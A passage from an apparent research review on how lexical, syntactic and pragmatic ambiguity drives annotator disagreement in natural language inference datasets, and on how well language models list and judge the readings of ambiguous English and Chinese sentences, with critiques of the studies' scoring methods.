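where $P(r)$ is the share who take reading $r$. In the cat example there are two readings, and each leads almost everyone to one label. In another pair, the premise is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again", and the hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 workers, 63 chose entailment and 35 neutral. Here everyone probably understands the sentences in the same way, and the question is how strongly a nod suggests agreement. The 63% could then reflect how likely a typical person thinks the hypothesis is. In the cat example, the 7–2 split reflects how many people took each reading, and perhaps none of them felt unsure. Vote counts estimate only $P(y)$, so they can't distinguish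 these cases.

### AmbiEnt's crowdworker experiment

To test whether distinct readings caused the disagreement, Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label AmbiEnt's ambiguous pairs before and after rewriting. They recruited from the 64 people who had worked on WANLI, of whom 43 took a qualification test, 34 passed and 29 took part. Workers earned $0.40 per pair, and the median worker made $19.13 an hour.

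Nine workers reviewed each pair in three steps, and each step appeared only after they had finished the previous one.

1. They saw the original pair and chose a single label, as in ordinary NLI annotation.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three candidate interpretations in random order, and marked each as possible or not. The instructions told them that this was subjective and that they should use their best judgement. Two candidates were the dataset's disambiguating rewrites. The other was a distractor, a similar sentence that the researchers added so that workers would not simply accept everything.
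3. They saw the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence, and chose one label for each version.

If a sentence had three readings, all three candidates were rewrites and there was no distractor.

Liu and colleagues made the distractors by machine-translating the ambiguous sentence into Yorùbá and back into English. They chose a language with little training data so that the result would be close to the original but often slightly wrong. "There will be more interesting seminars next quarter" came back as "There will be many more exciting conventions in the next half", which only one of nine workers accepted. Sometimes the translation was too good to work as a distractor. A sentence set in March, about a couple planning a wedding for "next December", came back as "It is March, and they are to be married in December", and eight of nine accepted it.

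Fleiss' kappa was 0.12 on the original pairs, only slightly better than chance, and 0.67 on the rewritten pairs. If the three labels were equally common, two workers would agree on about 41% of the original pairs and 78% of the rewritten ones, compared with a third by chance. Workers accepted the true readings 96.7% of the time and the distractors 46.7% of the time. On average, 93.7% of workers accepted all of a sentence's true readings.

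The table shows the votes on four of the pairs (E is entailment, N neutral and C contradiction). In the seminar pair the ambiguous sentence is the hypothesis, and in the others it is the premise.

| Ambiguous sentence | Original | One rewrite | Another rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. | 7 N, 2 C | "I'm worried": 9 N | "I'm sorry to share that": 9 C |
| John and Anna are married. | 5 N, 4 C | "both married": 7 N, 2 E | "married to each other": 9 C |
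| There will be more interesting seminars. | 7 E, 2 N | more seminars that are interesting: 9 E | seminars that are more interesting: 9 N |
| They plan their wedding for next December (said in March). | 3 E, 2 N, 4 C | December next year: 9 E | the coming December: 9 C |

Some votes don't fit any of the dataset's readings. The hypothesis for the December sentence, that the wedding will be next year, is true on one reading and false on the other, yet two workers chose neutral. They may have noticed both readings and, since they had to give one label, used neutral to mean "can't tell". If so, part of the disagreement on the original pairs is between people who noticed the ambiguity and people who didn't.

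The two entailment votes for "both married" have a different explanation. This rewrite removed one ambiguity but introduced an implicature, since saying that two people are "both married" hints that they are married to other people. That hint supports the hypothesis that John and Anna are not a couple.

### What the 89.7% figure measures

Liu and colleagues also report that crowdworkers agreed with AmbiEnt on 89.7% of pairs. A pair counts if the majority of its nine workers accepted all of the dataset's readings in the second step and chose the dataset's label for each of them in the third. The figure measures how often people approve readings that someone else has written out, not how often they find the readings themselves.

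Finding a reading is harder than approving one that someone else has written. Someone who has read the cat sentence only as a worry will easily recognise the other meaning on seeing "I'm sorry to share that", but might never have thought of it alone. Sometimes even both of the linguistics students annotating an AmbiEnt example missed a reading that Liu and colleagues later added. They don't report how often two students independently found the same readings, so we don't know how well people do unaided, though it is probably well below 89.7%.

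The figure also doesn't depend on workers rejecting the distractor, and it shouldn't, because some distractors are faithful paraphrases. A worker who accepted everything would pass the second step, so labelling the rewritten pairs is the harder part. The workers judged only the readings in the dataset, so the figure can't be used to tell whether AmbiEnt missed any.

Liu and colleagues use 89.7% as a reference point for their tests of language models. The comparison is reasonable when similar workers judge a model's own rewrites in the same way. It is misleading when a model has to predict a pair's label set without seeing the readings, because the workers saw them.

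### Whether ambiguity caused the disagreement

Agreement rose sharply after rewriting, and Liu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity "explains much of the label variation that emerges". This is plausible for the pairs in the experiment, but AmbiEnt's annotators had already judged all of them ambiguous, and most derived from patterns on which WANLI's workers had disagreed. The experiment therefore shows that ambiguity can produce a lot of disagreement, but not how much of the disagreement in SNLI or MNLI it causes. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary disputed pairs. The original labels on AmbiEnt's unambiguous pairs would also have been a useful comparison, because they would show how much these workers disagree when a pair has only one reading.

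A more serious problem is that the rewrites can raise agreement just by adding a fact, as in the example of the visiting aunt. If one version of the Sir James premise said that he "nodded in agreement" and another that he "nodded to show that he was listening", workers would probably agree on entailment for the first and neutral for the second. They might also accept both as possible interpretations, even though "nodded" has the same meaning in each.

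The Yorùbá distractors don't rule this out, since they test whether workers notice changed meaning, not added information. A better control would be a distractor that keeps the meaning but adds a detail that determines the label. If workers rejected those and accepted the true readings, the experiment would be much stronger evidence that they can tell existing meanings from added information. Without that control, the claim that AmbiEnt's rewrites select existing meanings depends on the judgement of its annotators and reviewers. When Liu and colleagues later had workers judge rewrites from language models, some accepted rewrites just repeated the sentence and added a clause affirming or denying the hypothesis.

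The order of the steps may also have increased agreement. Workers saw the rewrites side by side before labelling them, so they already knew which distinction mattered. Giving each rewrite to people who hadn't seen the others would have avoided this.

The best evidence for the readings account is probably that 93.7% of workers accepted every true reading, not that kappa rose. If two people accept both readings but choose different labels because they have to give one answer, they don't disagree about what the sentence can mean. A model of the distribution of opinion would still treat them as disagreeing.

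One of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results seems to count against the readings account. If people disagree because isolated sentences are ambiguous, more context should reduce disagreement. The researchers took Wikipedia sentences and replaced one word in each with a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term, to make hypotheses. Workers rated the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis against a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The benefit of fitting extra bell curves, a more direct sign of distinct groups of raters, rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then barely changed, at 0.22 for paragraphs.

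Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people rely on shared default interpretations when they have little context, and that more text invites more inferences about the speaker and the situation. They call the study exploratory, partly because longer texts take more effort to judge. Their result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' experiment, because a disambiguating rewrite addresses the ambiguity directly, while a paragraph of context may not mention it and can raise new questions. But the result suggests that more context alone won't remove the disagreement among NLI annotators.

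### Other sources of disagreement

Jiang and de Marneffe's ten categories give a rough idea of how often ambiguity causes disagreement in ordinary data. Their main sample has 450 pairs from the MNLI portion of ChaosNLI. The category counts add up to 508 because a pair can have more than one source of disagreement.

| Where the disagreement arises | Source | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | An inference is likely but not certain | 165 |
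| | The meaning of a word | 124 |
| | An implicature | 24 |
| | Typos or fragments | 22 |
| | Something the premise presupposes | 12 |
| Instructions | Whether both sentences concern the same people or events | 75 |
| | The hypothesis is a question | 15 |
| | The time at which to judge the hypothesis | 12 |
| Annotators | Overlooking a small addition in the hypothesis | 51 |
| | Relying on similar wording | 8 |

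The Sir James pair belongs to the largest category. In one example of a small addition, the hypothesis repeats the premise's claim about empty hospital beds and adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, but 97 of 100 workers chose entailment. Only 7 chose entailment when another hypothesis added that windsurfing equipment was available "all year round". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people accept an addition when it isn't the main point of the sentence.

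Whether ambiguity explains most of this disagreement depends on what counts as ambiguity. Liu and colleagues count two of the categories, word meaning and implicature, for a total of 148 of the 508 assignments (29%), though some of the word-meaning cases are vague. Jayaweera and Dorr count all five sentence-meaning categories, including uncertain inferences and typos, for a total of 347 assignments (68%). Both figures are rough, because two linguists judged what might have caused each disagreement without asking the original workers.

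Ambiguity doesn't always lead to disagreement either. In one pair, the premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics do. Although not all technology is electronic, 82 of 100 workers chose entailment. At least 80 workers agreed on 18% of the word-meaning pairs and 12.5% of the implicature pairs. So a researcher who uses split votes to find ambiguous pairs will miss some and pick up many pairs that workers dispute for other reasons.

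Jayaweera and Dorr nevertheless argue that ambiguity deserves priority. Clearer instructions can fix many disagreements that come from the guidelines, and some annotator habits, such as relying on similar wording, look more like error than interpretation. Ambiguity comes from the text itself, so in principle a program could detect it without knowing anything about the annotators. They propose a system that first decides whether a pair is ambiguous, then classifies the ambiguity, writes out the readings and labels each one. Their paper is a position paper, and they haven't tested the system.

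Jayaweera and Dorr also acknowledge that there is no established method for separating disagreements due to ambiguity from those due to guidelines or annotators. This is a serious difficulty for a system whose first stage has to separate them, as one of their own examples shows. The premise is that an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. They call this an ambiguity of implicature, where the label is entailment for readers who infer a waiting list and neutral for those who don't. But the inference could equally be a guess about the situation, and whether such a guess justifies entailment depends on how strict the instructions are.

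The causes of disagreement may not be fully separable, even in principle. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides them into data, task and annotator factors, but adds that these interact. For instance, people from different groups may systematically interpret the same ambiguous text differently. Such a disagreement comes from both the text and the annotators, so attributing it to only one would be arbitrary.

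### Whether the two sentences share a context

*On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies one source of disagreement, whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. It begins with an SNLI pair whose premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and whose hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction but, as with the two sinking boats, that label is correct only if both sentences describe the same scene.

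Most NLI instructions tell annotators to assume a shared context, but ChaosNLI's let workers decide whether to do so. Chen and colleagues checked 500 pairs from each of its SNLI and MNLI portions and found ambiguous reference in about 47% and 46% of them. Jiang and de Marneffe marked this problem in only 17% of their sample from the same MNLI portion. The figures don't contradict each other, because Jiang and de Marneffe were looking for likely sources of disagreement, while Chen and colleagues were checking whether the reference was ambiguous at all. But the gap shows how much an estimate of one cause depends on the question annotators answer.

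Chen and colleagues conclude that ambiguous reference partly explains human disagreement, but their evidence is mixed. For each pair of labels, they correlated the two labels' vote counts across sentence pairs, and took values near −1 to mean that workers distinguish the labels clearly. They write that workers separate contradiction from neutral better when the reference is clear, but their table shows the opposite. On SNLI, the correlation is −0.23 when the reference is clear and −0.61 when it is ambiguous. The values for entailment and neutral do fit their conclusion, at −0.74 when the reference is clear and −0.36 when it is ambiguous.

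This correlation is also a poor measure of agreement. Suppose that on three pairs nobody chooses entailment, and workers split 40–60, 50–50 and 60–40 between neutral and contradiction. The correlation is −1, because fewer votes for neutral always means equally many more for contradiction, even though people disagree heavily on every pair. Comparing the size of the majority on clear and ambiguous pairs would be more informative.

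A more convincing result is that the majority more often chose neutral when the reference was ambiguous, and entailment or contradiction when it was clear, as one would expect if some workers were unwilling to assume a shared context. Chen and colleagues also built RefNLI, a set of 1,143 pairs that match a claim with a sentence from Wikipedia, and added a separate "ambiguous" label for unclear reference. Three of them independently labelled the pairs for a sample of 102 claims and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83. So people with detailed guidelines can identify unclear reference quite consistently, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate this cause of disagreement from ambiguity within a sentence.

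### Telling error from variation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues' VariErr dataset addresses more directly whether errors explain the disagreement. It contains 500 pairs from the MNLI portion of ChaosNLI. In the first round, four annotators could choose several labels for a pair and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. In the second round, the same annotators judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it endorsed their own explanation in the second round.

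By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 pairs (37.6%). The two figures must use different definitions, because errors in 188 pairs would require at least 188 wrong labels. The larger figure presumably counts pairs where an annotator didn't endorse one of their own explanations, even if someone else's explanation still supported the label.

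Removing labels that annotators no longer endorsed (the self-check) raised agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that at least two of the other three annotators endorsed (the peer check) raised it to 0.69. This increase is partly automatic, because the filter discards the labels that most people reject. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 with the self-check and 1.28 with the peer check. Some variation therefore remained even after the peer check, and error alone can't easily explain it.

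The rise in agreement resembles the one in AmbiEnt's experiment, although the measures and pairs differ. Liu and colleagues raised agreement by spelling out readings, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues raised it by removing rejected labels. Neither result shows that the other cause is unimportant. A study that used both methods on the same unselected pairs could estimate how much each cause contributes to disagreement.

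An annotator's change of mind isn't a perfect test for error either. In one VariErr pair, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for it, so the label counts as an error. Two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense. The first annotator may have corrected a mistake or been persuaded by colleagues who had pointed out that the premise gives only the lowest price.

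*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to VariErr. Since the same people annotated and then re-evaluated the pairs, the model can estimate how difficult each pair is separately from stable differences between annotators, such as a habit of reading strictly. This helps identify who disagrees, but not why a pair is difficult, which can be due to ambiguity, a vague word or an uncertain inference.

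*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) looks for a cause of disagreement in the sentences' logical structure. If annotators often split over scope, they should mention logical structure more often when explaining their labels for pairs where it could cause disagreement. The study found the same mixture of error, conflict over logical structure and pragmatic inference in those pairs as in the others. Logical structure was also a weak predictor of how much people disagreed, with an effect size of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jayaweera and Dorr hope that linguistic features will help programs tell ambiguity from other causes of disagreement, but broad structural features like these probably won't be enough.

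## Stating the different readings of a sentence

Asking a language model to write out the readings of a sentence is one way to test whether it recognises an ambiguity. Liu and colleagues tested six models this way in 2023, the newest being GPT-4. They used only AmbiEnt's ambiguous pairs, and left out the 6.9% in which both sentences are ambiguous so that each question was about one sentence.

### The prompt

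The prompt identifies which sentence is ambiguous. When it is the premise, the instructions state that some ambiguity in the "context" (the premise) affects whether a "claim" (the hypothesis) is correct, and call for two or three interpretations of the context that lead to different judgements about the claim. The prompt then gives the pair, the question of whether the claim is true, false or inconclusive, and the start of the answer: "We don't know, because the context can be interpreted in many different ways". The model has to continue with a numbered list of rewrites of the ambiguous sentence, each followed by a verdict.

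For the pair about the cat and the car, a good answer would give the "I'm worried" rewrite with the verdict "inconclusive" (neutral) and the "I'm sorry to share that" rewrite with the verdict "false" (contradiction).

Each prompt starts with four pairs and their complete answers, followed by the test pair. Liu and colleagues drew the four pairs at random from the rest of the test set. These examples show the format and the kind of rewrite Liu and colleagues wanted, usually a small edit. Since nearly half of AmbiEnt's ambiguous pairs involve a pragmatic ambiguity, about nine in ten prompts would include at least one example of that type.

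All this makes the test easier than ordinary use, where nobody tells the model that a sentence has two readings. Tamas gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 116 riddles, sentences and sentence pairs, with four levels of instruction, from no mention of ambiguity to a direct mention. The models tended to consider only one meaning, but did better when the instructions explicitly mentioned ambiguity. In AmbiEnt's test, the hypothesis is a further hint, because the model can look for readings that would make it true and readings that would make it false.

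### Scoring by edited words

Liu and colleagues scored the answers automatically with EDIT-F1, a measure from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset of ambiguous questions. A rewrite copies most of the original sentence, so a measure of overall similarity would give a high score to almost anything. EDIT-F1 compares only the edits, meaning the words that a rewrite adds or deletes. If $G$ is the set of edits in the generated rewrite and $D$ is the set in the dataset's rewrite, then

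$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap D|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the dataset rewrites "I'm afraid the cat was hit" as "I'm worried the cat was hit", and a model writes "I'm concerned that the cat was hit". The dataset's edits are {−afraid, +worried} and the model's are {−afraid, +concerned, +that}. They share only the deletion of "afraid", so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4. The model's sentence expresses the right reading but scores low because it uses a synonym for "worried" and adds "that".

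The measure can also give credit to wrong answers. "I'm doubtful the cat was hit" is not a reading of the original sentence, but its edits are {−afraid, +doubtful}, so its precision, recall and F1 score are all 0.5. With the verdict "inconclusive", this wrong answer would score higher than the correct one.

The program uses the model's verdict to choose which of the dataset's rewrites to compare against. If the verdict is "true" and no reading in the dataset has the label entailment, the model's rewrite scores zero. This is harsh when the model has found a real reading that the annotators missed.

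EDIT-F1 is therefore better for roughly comparing models than for estimating how often a model is right. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which tests how models resolve ambiguous questions interactively, rejects EDIT-F1 and similar measures as "overly strict" and prone to false positives, and uses GPT-5 to judge answers instead. A model judge can treat "worried" and "concerned" as equivalent here, although it may make some of the same mistakes as the models it is judging.

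### Scoring by people

Liu and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge each model's answers to 50 randomly chosen pairs, with three workers per pair. The procedure matched that of their experiment on annotator disagreement, except that workers didn't label the original pair first. Nobody told them that a model had written the rewrites.

An answer counted as correct only if the majority accepted every rewrite as a possible interpretation and chose the same label as the model for each one. It didn't have to match AmbiEnt's own readings, so a model can get credit for a synonym or a reading that the dataset lacks.

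The table gives the 2023 results. LLaMA and GPT-3 had learned only to predict text, while the other four models had further training to follow instructions.

| Model | EDIT-F1 | Judged correct by workers | Pairs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 5.2 | 0% | 0 |
| LLaMA (65 billion parameters) | 10.0 | 10% | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 10.1 | 2% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | 14.5 | 4% | 2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 13.0 | 18% | 9 |
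| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 32% | 16 |

GPT-4 is best on both measures and FLAN-T5 is worst, but the order of the other models depends on the measure. InstructGPT has a slightly higher EDIT-F1 score than ChatGPT, but workers approved far fewer of InstructGPT's answers. Some of the differences could be due to chance. If GPT-4 and ChatGPT were equally good, a gap as large as 16 against 9 would still occur in roughly one in ten such comparisons.

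### Interpreting the 32% figure

Liu and colleagues compare GPT-4's rewrites, which scored 32%, with the linguists' rewrites in AmbiEnt, which scored about 90%. Crowdworkers judged both sets, but the 90% isn't a score for humans taking the same test as GPT-4.

The linguists' rewrites had also been through review, while GPT-4 had one attempt and couldn't discard anything. A fairer human baseline would give people the models' prompt and mix their rewrites with the models' before the workers judged them.

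The sample is also small. GPT-4 gave 16 correct answers out of 50, for a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 46%. The top of that range is far below the dataset's 90%, so GPT-4 clearly scored lower than the dataset, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Another difference is that nine workers judged the dataset's rewrites and only three judged GPT-4's. Suppose that each worker answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect answer with two readings involves four questions, two about the rewrites and two about the labels. It would pass about 99.6% of the time with nine workers and only 89% of the time with three. Using fewer workers would therefore lower GPT-4's score a little but could not explain most of the gap.

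The scoring also gives no credit for getting only some of the readings right. If GPT-4 got each of two readings right independently with probability $q$, then $q^2 = 0.32$ and $q$ is about 0.57, so it could have produced more than half of the individual readings correctly. But the readings are probably not equally hard, since one is often the meaning that most people notice first. A model that always found that reading and usually missed the other would also score poorly. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger models may favor common interpretations too strongly, so they didn't predict that scale alone would solve the problem. Publishing separate scores for each reading, along with how many people notice it first, would make it possible to check whether models miss the less obvious readings more often.

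### The shortcut of adding the hypothesis

Some answers that workers accepted may not show that the model understood the ambiguity. Liu and colleagues noticed that models of all kinds often repeated the ambiguous sentence and added a clause affirming or denying the hypothesis.

In one pair, the premise is "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" and the hypothesis is "He follows his dreams." The premise could mean that he ignores her advice in order to follow his dreams, or that she advises him to follow his dreams and he ignores her. ChatGPT repeated the premise and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "and therefore does not follow his dreams" for the other.

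These additions separate the readings. If he follows his dreams, he can't be ignoring advice to follow them, and if he doesn't, he can't be ignoring her advice in order to follow them. But ChatGPT could have written both clauses using only the hypothesis and the word "not", without identifying that "to follow his own dreams" can attach to either "ignores" or "advice".

The shortcut works well against the human scoring. Adding "and the hypothesis is true" to any sentence makes it entail the hypothesis, and adding a denial of the hypothesis makes it contradict the hypothesis, so workers will nearly always confirm the model's labels. The answer can fail only if workers find one of the rewrites implausible. Since every pair in the test is ambiguous, the additions will often match real readings.

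Rewrites can also add information. Take the premise "John opened the door again" and the hypothesis "John opened the door before." On one reading, the door had been open earlier, perhaps because someone else opened it, and the hypothesis is neutral. A model using the shortcut would write "John opened the door again, but he had not opened it before", which fits only that reading. But the rewrite also settles whether John had opened the door before, which the reading does not specify, so the label changes from neutral to contradiction. A worker who accepts the rewrite as possible will confirm the new label, and the answer can count as correct.

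EDIT-F1 is stricter about this example. AmbiEnt's labels for the pair are entailment and neutral, so a rewrite labeled contradiction scores zero. Even when the label is in the set, the extra words usually reduce precision. This may be one reason the two measures rank the models differently.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may therefore overestimate how well models can identify the source of an ambiguity. They don't report how many accepted answers used the shortcut, so readers can't correct the 32% for it. A revised test could ask the model to point to the ambiguous phrase before rewriting the sentence, or could withhold the hypothesis until the model has finished the rewrites.

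### English results since 2023

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no newer scores on AmbiEnt's generation test. The 32% figure is for GPT-4 in 2023 and isn't a reasonable estimate for current models, which are far more capable in general.

Later studies have used AmbiEnt for other purposes. Shore and colleagues, for instance, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 whether premises were ambiguous. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) uses AmbiEnt's sentences and their rewrites to study patterns inside models.

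Repeating the human evaluation would cost only about $60 per model, for three judgements on each of 50 pairs at the rate Liu and colleagues paid. The harder problem is that AmbiEnt has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its rewrites during training. A high score on new pairs would be more convincing.

*Trick or Neat* found signs of memorisation in a small test of this kind. It asked four open models with about 7 billion parameters to disambiguate 120 sentences based on patterns like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either the man or the woman may have the telescope. Some sentences replaced a word with a synonym, a random word or a rhyming one. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found that only Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 gave accurate readings, and only for the original sentences and those with synonyms. In some synonym cases, the model repeated the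 original sentence's readings instead of adapting them.

The failures on other sentences are harder to interpret. *Trick or Neat* classifies sentences with random or rhyming replacements as unambiguous, so a prompt that asks for disambiguation encourages the model to invent a reading. Mistral rewrote one sentence as "The man saw a woman near the location of the dress". This is a bad rewrite, but the original sentence had only one sensible reading.

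*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) studies ambiguous questions that a program has to turn into database queries. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly when prompted to list every interpretation of such a question. The paper instead keeps the interpretations that a model produces by default and trains a second model to add the missing ones. This helped regardless of which model had produced the defaults, which suggests that omitted readings were a large part of the problem. The approach is practical for database questions, but these are a narrow kind of text, and the result may not carry over to implicatures or figures of speech.

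### Chinese readings scored by a model

The closest recent counterpart to AmbiEnt's generation test is *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which collects 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences from everyday situations. Native speakers wrote out all the plausible readings of each sentence and a rewrite for each reading. The dataset includes lexical, syntactic and pragmatic ambiguities. One lexical example can mean either that the police find a door has no lock or that they find nobody has locked it, because the same Chinese word can be the noun "lock" or the verb "to lock".

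Models had to locate the source of the ambiguity, list the readings and write an unambiguous sentence for each. The prompt contained no hypothesis that they could affirm and deny as a shortcut. Wu and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), once asking only for possible meanings and once telling them that the sentence was ambiguous. They also tried adding worked examples, including some that a search program had chosen for their similarity to the test sentence.

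A reasoning model counted how many generated readings matched the annotators' readings, because checking so many by hand would have been expensive. Recall is the share of the annotators' readings that the tested model generated. Set F1 uses the EDIT-F1 formula with readings in place of edited words. The table shows five of the eight tested models.

| Model | Recall, plain prompt | Set F1, plain prompt | Set F1, told of the ambiguity | Set F1, told and given similar examples |
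|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.7% | 40.5 | 41.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.6% | 46.4 | 45.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.2% | 47.2 | 45.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 36.4% | 51.7 | 52.7 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 55.5 | 56.2 | 59.6 |

On these figures, even DeepSeek-R1 missed about 60% of the readings. Without examples, telling the models about the ambiguity made little difference, as four of the eight improved slightly and four got slightly worse. This seems to conflict with Tamas's result, but the plain prompt already asked for possible meanings, which may have been enough of a hint. Similar examples helped much more, especially for models without special training in reasoning.

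Suspiciously, no model produced exactly the right set of readings for any sentence in either basic condition, although most of the example sentences that Wu and colleagues print have just two readings. A possible reason is that each sentence was scored against four reference items. With this scoring, DeepSeek-R1's published average recall and set F1 on the plain prompt can be reproduced exactly by assuming that there were 136 test sentences and that the model matched two items on 82 of them, one on 52 and none on 2, with no unmatched answers. The same assumptions about the scoring reproduce the plain-prompt scores of the other seven models.

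If that reconstruction is right, the scoring may have counted a reading and its rewrite as separate items, so a model that gave both readings of a sentence would have matched only two of four items. Doing this on every sentence would give a set F1 of 66.7, close to the best score in the table. The models would then be missing fewer readings than the recall figures suggest. Wu and colleagues don't describe the scoring in enough detail to settle this, so their comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute numbers.

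The reconstruction also matters for far-fetched readings. Wu and colleagues write that models "overthink" when they know a sentence is ambiguous, and produce meanings that people would not consider. They don't count these cases, and if the scoring never recorded unmatched answers, set F1 didn't penalise the far-fetched readings either. They illustrate a related error with a sentence that leaves unclear who cried. The model recognised that something was unclear, but asked why the person was crying.

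### Missed and far-fetched readings in CHA-Gen

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* introduces a larger dataset, CHA-Gen, with 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous sentences and phrases. They cover 18 grammatical patterns that are potentially ambiguous according to a linguistic theory. Language models wrote most of the sentences, a parser and DeepSeek-R1 checked them, and two people reviewed the ones that DeepSeek-R1 had marked as ambiguous. Most of the sentences in CHAmbi, an older Chinese dataset, came from the internet. CHAmbi is closer to AmbiEnt because it uses NLI.

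CHA-Gen does not score the readings a model states. But the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to explain its judgements about ambiguity, and its explanations often state the readings it considered. The researchers describe three kinds of failure, with examples but no counts.

Sometimes a model misses a reading. For example, one phrase can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener". Qwen3-32B generated only the first meaning, along with the conclusion that no others existed.

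In other cases it lists far-fetched readings or treats missing information as ambiguity. One sentence can mean either that Xiaoming is the person someone likes or the person who likes something. The model suggested instead that "I", "he" or "everyone" might like Xiaoming, which only fills in the unstated subject of the first reading. The model still correctly judged the sentence to be the more ambiguous of a pair, so a test that checks only that judgment would have missed the error.

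The model can also give both readings and then reject one. It correctly explained that a phrase about machinery could mean "all the damaged machines" or "the completely damaged machines", but labeled the phrase unambiguous because the first meaning was more natural. This looks partly like a disagreement about how plausible a reading must be to count. AmbiEnt also excludes readings that are possible but implausible, and a model that has to answer yes or no must draw that line somewhere. Asking for the readings avoids some of this difficulty, because the answer shows which ones the model identified before it rejected any.

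The researchers also had Qwen models translate ambiguous sentences into English 50 times each. One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen3-8B, trained only to predict text, gave the first meaning in 36% of its translations and the second in 46%. The version trained to follow instructions gave the first every time, while the corresponding version of the larger Qwen3-14B always gave the second. A translator usually has to pick one meaning, so these results don't show that either model would fail to list both if asked. But a user who saw only one model's translations would not see that the phrase had another reading.

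## Judging which readings are possible and expecting them in what follows

A model that fails to write out a second reading might still recognise it when shown it. It might also continue a text in ways that fit either reading, without being asked about meaning. Liu and colleagues tested both abilities in 2023, using AmbiEnt's ambiguous sentences and the linguists' rewrites.

### Four statements about each reading

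The first test used only the ambiguous sentence from each NLI pair. Each prompt contained that sentence and a statement about its meaning, which the model had to label true or false. For the sentence about the cat, one prompt would be "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. This may mean: I'm worried the cat was hit by a car." Each reading appeared in four such statements, and the prompts included no worked examples.

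The statements follow the logic of words like "might" and "must". According to *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), philosophers and linguists have had success treating these words like "some" and "every". "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in some situation that the speaker can't rule out, and "It must be raining" is true if it is raining in all of them. The statements here apply this logic to readings instead of situations. If $R(a)$ is the set of readings of sentence $a$, then "may mean $d$" is true when $d \in R(a)$, and "can only mean $d$" is true when $R(a) = \{d\}$. The other two statements are the negations of these. Every sentence in the test has at least two readings and every rewrite expresses one of them, so the correct answers are the same for every sentence and rewrite.

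The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 2023. There don't seem to be published scores for newer models.

| Statement | Correct answer | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This may mean | True | 85.9 | 96.1 | 46.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 91.6 |
| This does not necessarily mean | True | 28.2 | 92.1 | 69.0 | 18.1 | 51.7 | 68.8 |
| This cannot mean | False | 100.0 | 11.8 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
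| This can only mean | False | 11.6 | 19.9 | 71.1 | 27.5 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| Average | | 56.4 | 55.0 | 57.8 | 49.6 | 57.7 | 63.0 |

GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy, at 63.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. It got all four statements right for 2.5% of readings, compared with 6.25% for guessing. For 76% of pairs of readings of the same sentence, it also gave contradictory answers, marking as true that the sentence may have either reading, that it can only have the first, and that it can only have the second.

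### How much depends on "can only mean"

Most of these poor results come from one statement, "can only mean", on which GPT-4 scored 9.9%. It averaged 80.7% on the other three. Because getting all four right requires getting this one right, GPT-4 could have done so for at most 9.9% of readings. Its scores on the other three imply that it got all three right for between 42% and 69% of readings, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

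The 76% figure adds little to this. GPT-4 accepted "may mean" for 91.6% of readings and "can only mean" for about 90%. At those rates, the contradiction would appear in about 68% of pairs even if all these answers were independent.

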